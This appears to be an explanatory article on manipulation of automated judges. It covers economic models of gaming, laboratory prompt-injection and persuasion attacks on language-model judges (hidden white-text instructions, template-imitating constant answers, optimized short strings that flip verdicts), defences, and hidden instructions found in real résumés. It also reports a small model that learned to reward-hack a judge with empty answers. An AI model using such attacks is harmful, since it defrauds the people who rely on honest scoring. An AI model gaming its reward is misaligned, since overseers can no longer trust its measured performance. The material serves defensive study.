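# Manipulation of automated scoring and judging systems by parties with money at stake

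## How automated judges work and why people with money at stake manipulate them

An automated judge is any system that turns a submission or a reading into a score, ranking or verdict without a person deciding each case. For example, a city that wants small firms to use less energy might offer $20,000 to every firm that scores at least 70 points. A firm uploads a written plan, the city's software fetches the firm's electricity readings from the utility, and a program works out the score. The treasury then pays every firm that qualifies. No official reads the plan unless a firm appeals.

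Employers now use automated judges to screen job applications, betting markets use them to settle wagers, and researchers use them to rank AI models and grade safety tests. In the United States, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers partly according to a computed risk score. In each of these settings, some person or firm, called the interested party, gains or loses money depending on the judge's result. The interested party may find it cheaper to manipulate the score than to earn it.

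### From submission to payout

The simplest automated judge is a fixed formula. The city sets in advance how many points a firm earns for each percentage point it cuts from its electricity use, and anybody can check the result by hand. Engineers derive a trained classifier's rule from past cases. They collect the records of earlier firms, have experts mark each firm as deserving or undeserving, and use an algorithm to find the weights that best reproduce the experts' marks. Nobody chooses those weights directly, because they depend on whatever patterns the old records contain.

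A language-model judge is an automated judge that uses a large language model to read the material and give the score or verdict. The operator writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Software joins the rubric and the firm's plan into one text and gives it to the model, which generates a score and often some reasons. The software then passes the score to the payment system. Developers can train a model to give the operator's text priority over the firm's, but no hard barrier separates the two.

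There are four points of attack between the application and the money. The first is the submission, where the firm can write whatever it likes. The second is the data source the software draws on, in this case the electricity meter, which is on the firm's own premises. The third is the judge itself. An outsider might steal its weights, alter its code, or send in trial applications to learn what scores well. The fourth is the people who run the judge. They choose it, set the passing score, pay the contractor who maintains it, and hear the appeals.

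### Five ways to raise a score

A bakery that wants the city's grant has one honest way to raise its score and four others.

| Practice | Definition | What the bakery does | Point of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest improvement | Raising the score by improving the quality that the city wants to measure | Insulates its ovens and uses less power | None |
| Gaming | Raising the score within the rules, without improving that quality | Puts its staff through a short online energy course, because certificates earn points | The submission |
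| Hidden instruction | Text in a submission, for the machine and not for human readers, that tells the judge what to conclude | Adds a line in white type on a white page directing the model to award full marks | The submission, and through it the judge |
| Input tampering | Falsifying the data, sensor or source that the judge relies on, while the judge itself works as its designers intended | Makes the meter record less power than the ovens use | The data source |
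| Capture | Influence by an interested party over those who choose, run, pay or overrule the judge | Offers a well-paid job to the contractor who sets the weights | The people |

A hidden instruction is a form of prompt injection, the general name for slipping commands into text that a language model processes.

The practices leave different traces. After gaming, every document is genuine and the bakery has broken no rule, so an investigator has nothing to prosecute. A hidden instruction can sit in a plan whose figures are all true, and the evidence is that line of text, if somebody kept the original file. After input tampering, an engineer who inspects the city's program will find nothing wrong with it, because it scored a false reading correctly. Capture may leave no trace in the file, the meter or the code, since the contractor was allowed to change the weights.

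### When manipulation pays

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this kind of choice. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence when it promises more, on average, than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders in this account have ordinary motives and differ from other people in their costs and benefits. For a party that cares only about expected money, and whose alternative is to do nothing, manipulation pays when

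*pG* − *c* > *qL*

Here *p* is the chance that the manipulation works, *G* the gain if it does, *c* the cost of trying, *q* the chance of being caught and *L* the loss if caught.

Suppose the bakery considers tampering with its meter. The grant is worth $20,000, tampering works half the time and costs $500, and exposure would cost the bakery $50,000 in fines and lost business. The expected gain before any penalty is $10,000 − $500 = $9,500. Dividing by $50,000 gives 0.19, so the city deters the bakery only if it catches more than 19% of tamperers.

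If the prize is instead a contract worth $1 million and the other numbers stay the same, the left side rises to $499,500. Even certain detection would cost the manipulator only $50,000, so no detection rate would deter manipulation.

The obvious response is to raise *L*. Becker points out that a heavier fine costs the public almost nothing, whereas catching more offenders takes police and courts. In his model, the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders combines very large penalties with very rare detection. But many offenders cannot pay such penalties. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms whose legal liability exceeds their assets and insurance. The paper is about accidents, but the same limit applies to any fine. If the bakery owns $50,000, it can lose only $50,000 to a $5 million fine. Prison can raise *L* further, and Becker's model converts prison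 terms into a money equivalent, but a prosecutor must then prove that a named person committed a crime.

In the million-dollar case, recovering the gain deters more than a bigger fine that nobody can collect. In the worked example, as in Becker's formula, the offender keeps the proceeds after being caught. The legal reference site FindLaw describes a variant in which the offender loses them. If the city takes back the money whenever it catches a cheat, and if success and detection are independent, the condition becomes *p*(1 − *q*)*G* − *c* > *qL*. A detection rate above roughly 91%, which is hard to reach but possible, then deters the million-dollar bidder, and about 16% is enough for the bakery.

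The incentive to tamper also depends on what an applicant could gain honestly. Suppose the bakery could be sure of the grant by spending $15,000 on insulation, which would leave it $5,000 ahead. Tampering would then have to be worth more than $5,000, rather than more than zero, and the detection rate needed to deter it would fall from 19% to 9%. A judge therefore needs less policing when deserving applicants can satisfy it at a reasonable price.

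Automation lowers *c*. Human officials' judgments vary from person to person and from day to day, but a program applies the same rule to every submission. A trick that works once therefore keeps working until the operator changes the program. If a consultant spends $5,000 discovering a trick and sells it to a hundred firms, the cost of discovery is $50 per firm.

The condition lists the quantities that a defence has to change. It does not forecast what interested parties will do, because they rarely know *p* or *q* and many are not neutral towards risk. Becker cites research on seven serious crimes in the United States in which the likelihood of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of punishment did. He inferred from this that offenders like risk, but according to FindLaw, that inference fails in models where conviction also takes away the gain. Neither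 finding concerns firms that cheat a scoring program.

### Goodhart's law

Gaming is a special case because it breaks no rule. For the bakery that collects certificates, *qL* is close to zero, so the practice is profitable whenever *pG* exceeds *c*. The remedy has to come from the design of the score, and the difficulty of designing one has had a name for decades.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the remark in full. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with spreading it.

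Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional form, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on the measure also selects for whatever else affects it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Lower electricity use can mean that a firm is saving energy, but a firm whose use drops by 95% has probably closed. In the causal form, two things are correlated but neither causes the other. Keen owners both save energy and send their staff on courses, but the courses save no energy. In the adversarial form, an opponent manipulates the measure on purpose.

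People with money at stake look for causal gaps in the scoring. A bakery that wants more points looks for features that it can change cheaply and that raise its score without serving the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes such a gap in a program that scores a language model's answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the program may learn to reward length, and picking the highest-scoring answers then yields longer ones that are no better. The experiments did not cover deliberate manipulation, because the models were too weak to attempt it, though human applicants can. The paper warns that its results may break down once models can too.

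El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how badly a measure fails depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between score and true quality, meaning how common very large gaps are. If very large gaps are extremely rare, the top scorers are still mostly good. As the tail gets longer, high scores increasingly reflect the gap rather than quality, and pushing the score further becomes useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form). Cheap certificates in unlimited supply lengthen the tail because any firm can now raise its score as far above its true quality as it likes.

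### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the contest between a classifier's designer and an applicant as a game. It starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to select pupils, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread.

The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant sees *f* and may change its features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), choosing the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Going from rejection to acceptance raises *f* by 2, so Contestant changes its features only if the cost is below 2. Jury wants *f*(*y*) to match the correct classification of *x*.

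Suppose the city wants to reward firms that cut their electricity use by at least 15%, and scores them on two features. In its old records, such firms also held about ten course certificates, and the algorithm trained on those records gives 2 points for each percentage point of saving and 4 for each certificate. A firm needs 70 points to pass. A print shop with a 16% saving and ten certificates scores 72 and passes. The bakery, with a 5% saving and two certificates, scores 18. Each further percentage point of saving would cost it $4,000, so it would have to spend $104,000 to pass through savings alone. Certificates cost $50 each, so it can reach 70 by buying thirteen more for $650. The city then pays it $20,000, although its saving is still 5%.

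Hardt and colleagues show how Jury should respond when the cost of each change is known and the costs add up, as they do here. Each feature should be weighted in proportion to what it costs to change. One percentage point of saving would then count for as much as 80 certificates, so certificates would barely affect the score. The threshold should also rise by as much as an applicant would be willing to pay for. At $4,000 a point, a $20,000 grant justifies buying up to five points, so the city sets the threshold at 20% to select firms that start at 15% or more. The print shop needs four more points, pays $16,000 and gets in. A dairy that starts at 12% would have to spend $32,000, which is more than the grant, so it makes no change.

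The print shop is now classified correctly, but it paid for that and keeps only $4,000 of its grant, even though the city wanted this firm from the beginning. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, reports that some researchers count such effort as a social cost that a designer should keep low. Others find that classification can widen inequality when applicants have unequal budgets for this effort. The game also assumes that an applicant's true classification stays the same when its features change. If the print shop's extra saving is real, the city has gained something that Jury's payoff leaves out.

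Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are what they call separable, meaning that each state has a price that does not depend on how the applicant reached it. Books and certificates fit this reasonably well. For general cost functions, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time on large problems. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model to applicants who value the same verdict differently, as a bakery and a supermarket chain would.

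Hardt and colleagues also tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They treated some features, such as the number of words, as easy for a spammer to change, and others, such as the presence of a web link, as harder because changing them would defeat the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little and even when the assumptions about difficulty were wrong. The researchers calculated how spammers would best respond rather than observing real ones.

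The city could keep its weights secret, but Hardt and colleagues call secrecy fragile because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. They allow that secrecy may still be necessary for accuracy in some cases.

A more basic limit of reweighting is that it relies on some features being hard to fake. A hidden instruction takes no effort to write, and when it succeeds it can raise any submission to full marks, so no choice of weights and thresholds can separate deserving submissions from the rest. Laboratory tests can measure how often such instructions succeed.

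### Judges with interests of their own

Jury's only goal is accuracy, but real operators also have budgets, reputations and customers to consider, and Laufer and colleagues account for this in their model. Society wants to identify people or firms with some property but cannot test for it, so it delegates to an evaluator, who designs a test for these subjects. The model distinguishes four sets of possible situations: those that society values, those that suit the evaluator, those that pass the test, and those that the subject can reach with the effort available. A situation may belong to any combination of the four, which gives sixteen cases.

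This separates three gaps that people tend to confuse when they complain about a "bad score". A subject's performance may differ from its ability, through bad luck or gaming. The test may measure the evaluator's target poorly. Or the evaluator may aim for something that society never asked for. Suppose the mayor of the energy-saving city wants to announce five hundred grants before an election, and the programme office lowers the passing standard until five hundred firms qualify. The evaluator's own interest has changed the result, but this is not capture, because nobody bribed or pressured the office. The firms that benefit have no reason to object.

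University grading works in a similar way. Laufer and colleagues cite a study of 200 American colleges and universities in which A grades made up 15% of all letter grades in 1960 and 43% in 2009. Students like high grades, instructors who give them tend to receive better evaluations, and the university hopes that happy alumni will donate. Outsiders lose, such as employers who can no longer tell graduates apart. In the incentive condition, *q* drops towards zero when the judge and the judged both benefit from the same error, unless an outsider checks.

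The model also complicates the moral case against gaming. Laufer and colleagues describe law schools that teach golf to students, especially women, who have never played it, because elite firms do much of their networking on the course. A student who learns golf to get hired improves her chances without becoming a better lawyer, which is gaming in the ordinary sense. But if the firm uses golf as a stand-in for social class, her lessons help correct an unfair test. An applicant who games an automated judge may also have a fair complaint about what it rewards. Such a complaint does not excuse falsifying a meter, because the victims include honest firms competing for the same money.

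*Strategic Evaluation*, a conceptual paper, explains why it is hard to prove that evaluators have bent their tests, but it doesn't estimate how often they do so. Every measurement has errors, so an evaluator with a hidden aim can blame them for results that serve that aim. Laufer and colleagues draw on auditing research to argue that self-evaluation often falls short and that high-stakes systems need outside oversight, though they concede that the overseers may need overseers too. In their example from athletics, the organisers of the Tokyo Olympics spent heavily on a springy track that would help runners break records. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, limits how springy a track may be, but it too gains publicity when a record is broken.

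## Laboratory attacks on language-model judges

A bad submission can earn a good score from a language-model judge because the submission is part of the text from which the judge produces its score. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of the field, define such a judge as a function

*R* = *P*(*X*, *C*)

Here *X* is the material to judge, *C* is the context (instructions, a rubric and perhaps some examples) and *R* is the resulting score, ranking or preference. The formula keeps *X* and *C* apart, but the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. For a judge that answers only Yes or No, Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the verdict as one number:

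*F* = *z*(No) − *z*(Yes)

The two *z* values are the model's raw scores for each word, and the verdict is Yes when *F* is negative. Any token in the sequence can change *F*, whether from the rubric or the applicant.

A submission can exploit this by including instructions, which the model may follow as if the operator had written them. It can also copy the tone or layout of good work. The survey describes tests for twelve biases in judges, and finds that some models favour longer answers or answers in a particular position. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that digital signatures and encryption do not prevent these attacks, because the text does come from the applicant.

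Some attacks happen earlier, while the operator is building the judge. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Tong and colleagues tripled an attacker's score by corrupting 1% of a judge's training data. Ding and colleagues cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness tasks by up to 27.9% by making small edits to its rubric, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed normal. Most applicants control only their own submission. Editing a rubric takes access to it, which in practice means an insider or capture, but corrupting the training data may not require such access. In the weakest attack that Tong and colleagues tested, the attacker could only plant content online, and scores still rose by 20%.

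### The constant answer of 2024

Automatic benchmarks rank language models by having a judge compare or score their answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program that returned the same text to every prompt could win. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts, the judge (GPT-4-1106-Preview) chose between that text and a real model's answer.

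Answers that stayed the same for every question won less than 1% of comparisons when they praised themselves or simply told the judge to pick them. A fixed answer that imitated the layout of the judge's form won 76.8%, because the judge treated the imitation as the real question and answers. An automated search for a better opening raised this to 86.5%, when the best verified real model had 57.5%. The improved answer also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, level with the leader's 82.6, and 9.55 out of ten on MT-Bench, where the leader had 8.96. The researchers built it without seeing the benchmarks' questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented the attack.

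AlpacaEval corrects its results for judges' preference for long answers, to stop models from gaming the benchmark with length. The constant answer was short and empty, and this correction raised its win rate by almost ten percentage points, from 76.9%.

That experiment used a judge from November 2023. Researchers have since found that the imitation is often unnecessary. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues got a range of judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, to accept a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer in up to 80% of cases. Zhao's team also trained a judge on such examples, which brought its error rate on them close to zero.

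### RobustJudge: fifteen attacks compared

Early studies each tested their own attack on their own choice of models, which made the results hard to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore built RobustJudge, a framework for testing 15 attacks and 8 defences on the same eight tasks, ranging from translation to mathematics, with 13 models in all. For each item, the researchers took a good reference answer from an existing dataset and had a small model write a deliberately poor one, which people checked. An attack then altered the poor answer. The judge either scored the altered answer out of ten or compared it with the reference answer, with the two presented in both orders.

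Eight of the attacks use simple fixed recipes, and seven use a computer search to find effective wording. The strongest was a recipe that combines several simple tricks. In translation tests on four judges, it succeeded in 94.55% of cases when the judge scored one answer and 51.06% when it compared two. The more elaborate searches often failed to carry over from one model to another, at least within the computing budgets the researchers allowed.

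The 94.55% figure overstates what an applicant would gain. RobustJudge counts an attack as successful if the score rises relative to the measured quality of the content. This includes cases where the inserted text makes an answer measurably worse but the score stays the same, so the applicant gains nothing. The 51.06% figure is the share of comparisons in which the judge failed to prefer the better answer, including any it would have got wrong without the attack. Choosing at random would fail 50% of the time, so the judges did about as well as chance under attack.

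Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 82.82% of cases on average, although they shifted its scores by a mean of only about 1.2 points out of ten, adjusted for content. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 92.10% and 2.6 points, and one attack shifted its scores by 8.6 points. Models trained specifically as judges did no better as a group than general-purpose ones.

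The judge's prompt template changed the results as much as the choice of model did. One attack on Mistral-7B succeeded in 37.5% of comparisons under a plain template and in 96.25% under the template from Arena-Hard. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack never succeeded under the Arena-Hard template but succeeded in 73.33% of comparisons under Google's Vertex template. An operator who adopts a template because it protected a different judge may therefore make their own judge easier to attack.

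Li, Xu and colleagues then searched for a better template, changing one component at a time. The resulting template has the judge write its own translation before assessing the candidates, and it cut the Mistral figure from 96.25% to 14.17%. They claim that the new template consistently beats the existing ones, but their results show an exception for OpenChat-3.5, the model they tuned it on. Attacks on that model succeeded on average 2.1% of the time with the Arena-Hard template and 6.1% with the new one.

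Open-ended tasks were the easiest to attack. Judges failed to prefer the better answer in 74.0% of comparisons of code summaries and 69.6% of text summaries, but in only about 30% of comparisons in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. A firm's written energy plan is more like a summary than a mathematics problem, so judges that score such plans are probably among the more vulnerable.

The framework also includes a test of a commercial product, Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge. Standard attacks barely moved its scores. A search tailored to the product, followed by long irrelevant padding, raised the overall score of a flawed answer to about 8 out of 10. On the Plus version, however, some lengths of padding lowered the overall score to about 1, so an attacker who could not check the score before submitting would risk a very low score. The experiment covers only one answer.

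### Persuasion without commands

An applicant can also try to sway a judge without giving it any orders. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions of mathematics problems, where rhetoric should make no difference. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, and asked 14 judges to score them from 0 to 5. Their seven strategies were:

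- consistency (the judge has approved such work before)
- majority (most people agree with the solution)
- flattery of the judge
- reciprocity (the writer's effort deserves a fair return)
- pity
- authority (an expert has checked it)
- identity (a judge that values logic will agree)

The paper gives detailed results for four judges on six benchmarks, or 24 combinations. Reciprocity raised the score in 23 of them, consistency in 22 and pity in only 7. The increases were small. Where consistency worked, it added 3.55% on average, or roughly a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The largest single increase was 8.0%, for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some strategies lowered scores, as claims of majority support did for GPT-4o on all six benchmarks.

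The judges' errors before any persuasion were much larger than the effect of persuasion. GPT-3.5-turbo gave incorrect solutions an average score of about 4 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them about 3. A tenth of a point on this scale corresponds to two points out of a hundred, which would rarely matter except to a firm just below the pass mark, such as one that scores 69 when it needs 70.

Combining two strategies had a stronger effect. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the best pair (consistency and identity) raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. The researchers also had this model compare two solutions to each of 100 questions, with persuasion added to only one of them. The consistency strategy raised the persuasive solution's win rate from 36% to 42%. Almost all of the gain came from ties, since the other solution's win rate fell only from 41% to 40.5%.

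### Short strings that turn No into Yes

The constant answer of 2024 contained a long run of gibberish that a person would notice at once. Li, Wu and Liu looked instead for sequences of at most seven tokens that a model might plausibly write by itself. The judges they attacked had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer, mostly in mathematics. Their method, AdvJudge-Zero, uses a model's own predictions to propose sequences and keeps those that change a judge's verdict from No to Yes.

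The strings flipped more than 90% of correct rejections in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, across six open-weight models. In this test, the string replaced the whole answer, and a rejection counted as flipped if any string in the pool worked. One pool held 936 strings. The median success rate of a single string was 30.3%.

The researchers also attached the strings to complete wrong solutions. The average success rate was 58.1% against the specialised mathematics judge Omni-Judge, 27.5% against Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% against the Qwen and Gemma models. Two judges trained for this kind of checking accepted none of the wrong solutions. Most applicants must submit something that looks like an application, so these lower figures are a better guide to their chances of fooling a judge.

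A judge that rarely accepts wrong answers under one attack can still be vulnerable to another. A judge called general-verifier accepted under 4% of wrong answers when the attack strings came from other models, but 32% on one mathematics dataset when the researchers aimed an attack at its template.

### Pressure after the verdict

A judge can also change its verdict during a conversation. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (June 2026), Dutta and Moharir gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. When they repeated the question, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider.

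The researchers then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected, and 49% of verdicts changed. Claiming that outside experts disagreed worked best, changing 74% of verdicts, more than giving actual reasons did. Under this appeal to authority, agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%. In close cases, where the two judges had disagreed at the start, 75% of verdicts changed, compared with 43% elsewhere. The judges reported confidence of at least 70 out of 100 throughout, so an operator could not use low confidence to find the verdicts most likely to change.

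A second test suggests that the 49% is high. Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's first verdict, so about half of the arguments supported it. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges chose the answer being argued for 1.8 percentage points less often than after a neutral request. If arguing against a verdict had reversed it 49% of the time here too, that answer would have gained roughly 24 points. The pressure in this test changed verdicts without moving them towards the answer it supported, but that may be enough for a party that has already lost, because with two candidates any reversal helps the loser.

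Further challenges did not always leave more verdicts changed. In a sequence of three challenges, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after the first, 39.0% after the second, which appealed to authority, and 18.6% after the third, which presented evidence. An operator can avoid the problem by sending appeals to a person, or to a fresh copy of the judge that is never given the loser's arguments.

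### Defences and their costs

Li, Xu and colleagues tested their eight defences on translation. The table gives six of them.

| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on honest submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject text that a language model finds improbable | 60% | 28% | Rejects 57% |
| Ask another language model to spot attacks | 60% | 27% | Rejects 33% |
| Split the text into different tokens | 60% | 17% | Preserves only 30% of normal scoring |
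| Mark where the submission begins and ends | 60% | 61% | Preserves 93% of normal scoring |
| Repeat the instructions after the submission | 60% | 64% | Preserves 92% of normal scoring |
| Reserve special markers for the operator's text (adapted from a method called StruQ) | 66% | 60% | Preserves 84% of normal scoring |

The filters in the first two rows stop many attacks, but few public programmes could accept how many honest applicants they reject. Suppose 1,000 firms apply for the city's energy grant and 50 of them include an attack in their plans. At these rates, about 30 attacks would succeed with no defence and about 14 with the language-model detector, which would also reject about 317 of the 950 honest firms. The rates varied widely between the six translation directions in the test, so the results for energy plans might be much better or worse. The city could have an official review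 flagged plans instead of rejecting them, but this would take staff time.

Filters are weakest against text that looks normal. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack by Shi and colleagues whose wording is optimised partly to look natural, and detectors missed between 40% and 100% of these attacks. Li, Wu and Liu removed every string that contained odd symbols, formatting markers or verdict words. This cut Omni-Judge's false acceptance rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Sending a single everyday word in place of an answer made the Qwen model accept between 50% and 87% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

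Separating instructions from data with markers did little to stop the attacks in these tests, probably because a marker is just more text in the same sequence, and the model can ignore it. None of these versions involved training the judge to prioritize the operator's text, which may work better.

Warnings also have limited value. Hwang and colleagues told one judge to ignore attempts at persuasion, which weakened appeals to consistency and pity but not those to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make it easier to persuade, because the persuasive phrases appeared in its reasoning.

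Attacks succeed less often against a committee of judges than against a single judge if the committee is large enough. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time against committees of three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. Attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each judging alone, succeeded between 25.3% and 45.7% of the time, so a committee of three was no clear improvement on one strong model. A committee of seven also requires seven times as many model calls as a single judge.

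A committee of judges can give less protection than expected. Suppose an attack works on each of seven judges independently with a probability of 30%. It then wins a majority vote about 13% of the time. If the probability is 60%, it wins about 71% of the time, and the committee is worse than a single judge. Models also share weaknesses, so their errors are not independent. According to the survey, Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks on one open model worked on another in 50% to 63% of cases.

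Training judges on attacks labelled as wrong answers, known as adversarial training, produced the largest improvement. Li, Wu and Liu trained each judge on 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers. Qwen3-30B's false acceptance rate on attack strings it had not seen in training fell from 98.33% to 0.42%. The model still accepted 99.92% of correct answers, though these were in the same format as the training examples.

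The success of this training depended on the choice of examples. Training Omni-Judge on a plain sample of the strings did not lower the share of attacks it accepted (30.42% before, 32.25% after). Drawing equally on nine types of string reduced that share to 10.00%, and to about 12% on 3,954 newly discovered strings. Small training sets gave erratic results. After training on five strings, the judge accepted only 83.5% of correct answers. After training on fifty, most of them of two types, it accepted 99.92% of the unseen attacks, far more than with no training. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which an operator who rents a closed model may not have.

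The same researchers also tested the defence against attacks that no person had designed. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever Qwen3-30B accepted its answer. Over ten runs with the untrained judge, the small model collected an average of 655 rewards for wrong answers, and in five runs it came to rely heavily on them. With the trained judge, the average was 42, and the small model did not come to rely heavily on such rewards in any run. Across these runs and a similar set on a second dataset, 88% of the wrong answers that the untrained judge accepted were empty, so the small model had again produced a constant answer, this time without human design. Training the judge removed over 99% of those cases.

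### From success rates to incentives

These experiments estimate *p*, the chance that the manipulation works, in the condition *pG* − *c* > *qL*. The attackers faced no penalty and no money was at stake, so the results don't measure the chance of being caught or how many people would try.

Even *p* could be higher or lower outside the laboratory. The attackers in RobustJudge did not know which defence they faced, and an attacker who knew could adapt to it. But several of the methods let an attacker query the judge or a similar model many times before choosing a text. A firm that applies for a grant once a year and never sees how the judge responds to drafts would do worse.

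The age of the models adds to the uncertainty. The newest judge with a published attack success rate in these experiments is GPT-5, from August 2025, and many of the others are far older. *INFUSE* (2026) describes 26,220 attack runs on 19 models, including the 2026 models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these models were acting as agents that carry out tasks, not as judges. Agents and judges share a basic weakness because both receive instructions and outside text together, but attack success rates may differ between them.

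An imperfect defence can still reduce the incentive to cheat. With *c* close to zero, a hidden instruction pays whenever *q* is below *pG*/*L*. For the bakery, with $20,000 to win and $50,000 to lose, an attack that works 60% of the time pays unless the city catches at least 24% of cheats. If a filter cuts the success rate to 27%, the city needs to catch only 11%. It can catch cheats only if it keeps the original files and searches them, which is how investigators have found hidden instructions in real documents.

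## Hidden instructions in job applications, research papers and court filings

White text on a white page is invisible to a person, but a program that extracts text from the file reads it normally. People have hidden instructions to language models this way in job applications, research papers and at least one lawsuit. They hoped that someone would give the document to a model and that the instructions would help them get a job, a publication or a court order.

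### Job applications

Job applications often go first to an applicant tracking system, software that employers use to collect, search and filter résumés. Older systems match keywords, and some newer ones use language models. A recruiter may never open an application that the software ranks low.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés for hidden text. The recruitment software company hireEZ supplied the files after removing names and contact details. The 83,277 résumés from a product that matches applicants to jobs cover July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405, from employers' tracking systems, go back to July 2019.

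Their main detector works in two stages. First, a program checks each piece of text for a font smaller than 4 points, a colour almost identical to the background, and two other signs that the text leaves hardly any mark on the page. About 2% of résumés contain such text. A language model then reads only those excerpts and decides whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a scrap of watermark from a file converter. This costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, or $20 for the whole collection. A second detector gives a model both the extracted text and pictures of the pages, and asks what appears only in the text. It was more precise but cost 134 times as much, so the researchers used the first for their main count.

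They ran both detectors on 62,029 of the résumés and inspected samples by hand. All 100 sampled résumés that both detectors had flagged contained deliberately hidden text, as did 60 of 100 that only the first had flagged. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged.

In the full collection, the first detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss some cases, but they also estimate that 14% of its flags are wrong, and removing those leaves about 0.9%. The sample of unflagged résumés is too small to reliably estimate how many cases the detector missed. Even if 3% of unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would include none about one time in twenty.

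Most of the flagged résumés, 90.5% in the newer set and 95.7% in the older one, contained hidden keywords rather than instructions. The keywords included lists of skills, invented experience and requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applicants hide them for keyword searches to find, and were already doing so in 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models. Hiding a list of real skills comes close to gaming, but hiding invented ones is an ordinary lie that only software will see. The published shares imply that about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained instructions to a model.

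The share of résumés with hidden text in the employers' systems stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of discovery caused the decline, but they did not test either explanation. In the job-matching product, the number of résumés with hidden text kept growing even as their share fell, because more people were applying.

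The instructions were crude. About 60% combined several simple tricks, 28% were plain requests, and none used the computer-optimised strings that researchers have developed in the lab. Existing detectors still did badly on these résumés, because they are designed to catch commands and most of the hidden text reads like normal résumé content. Two detectors found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated résumés in a test set. A third detector found 87%, but less than 1% of its alarms were correct.

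### Whether hidden text gets anyone an interview

The hireEZ files don't record who got an interview, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the tricks on working hiring systems. They suspect that bare instructions often fail. Screening software tends to split a résumé into fields such as education and skills, and a sentence that fits no field may never reach the part of the system that makes the decision.

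Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested prompt injection on invented résumés. They gave a model ten applications for an IT support job and asked it to rank them. One application contained either an added sentence of praise or an order to rank that candidate above all the others. In some pools all ten candidates had five years of experience, while in others five of them had ten years. The table shows how many places the added text gained the candidate on average.

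| Model | Added text | Candidates all equal | Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | Weaker candidate in a mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

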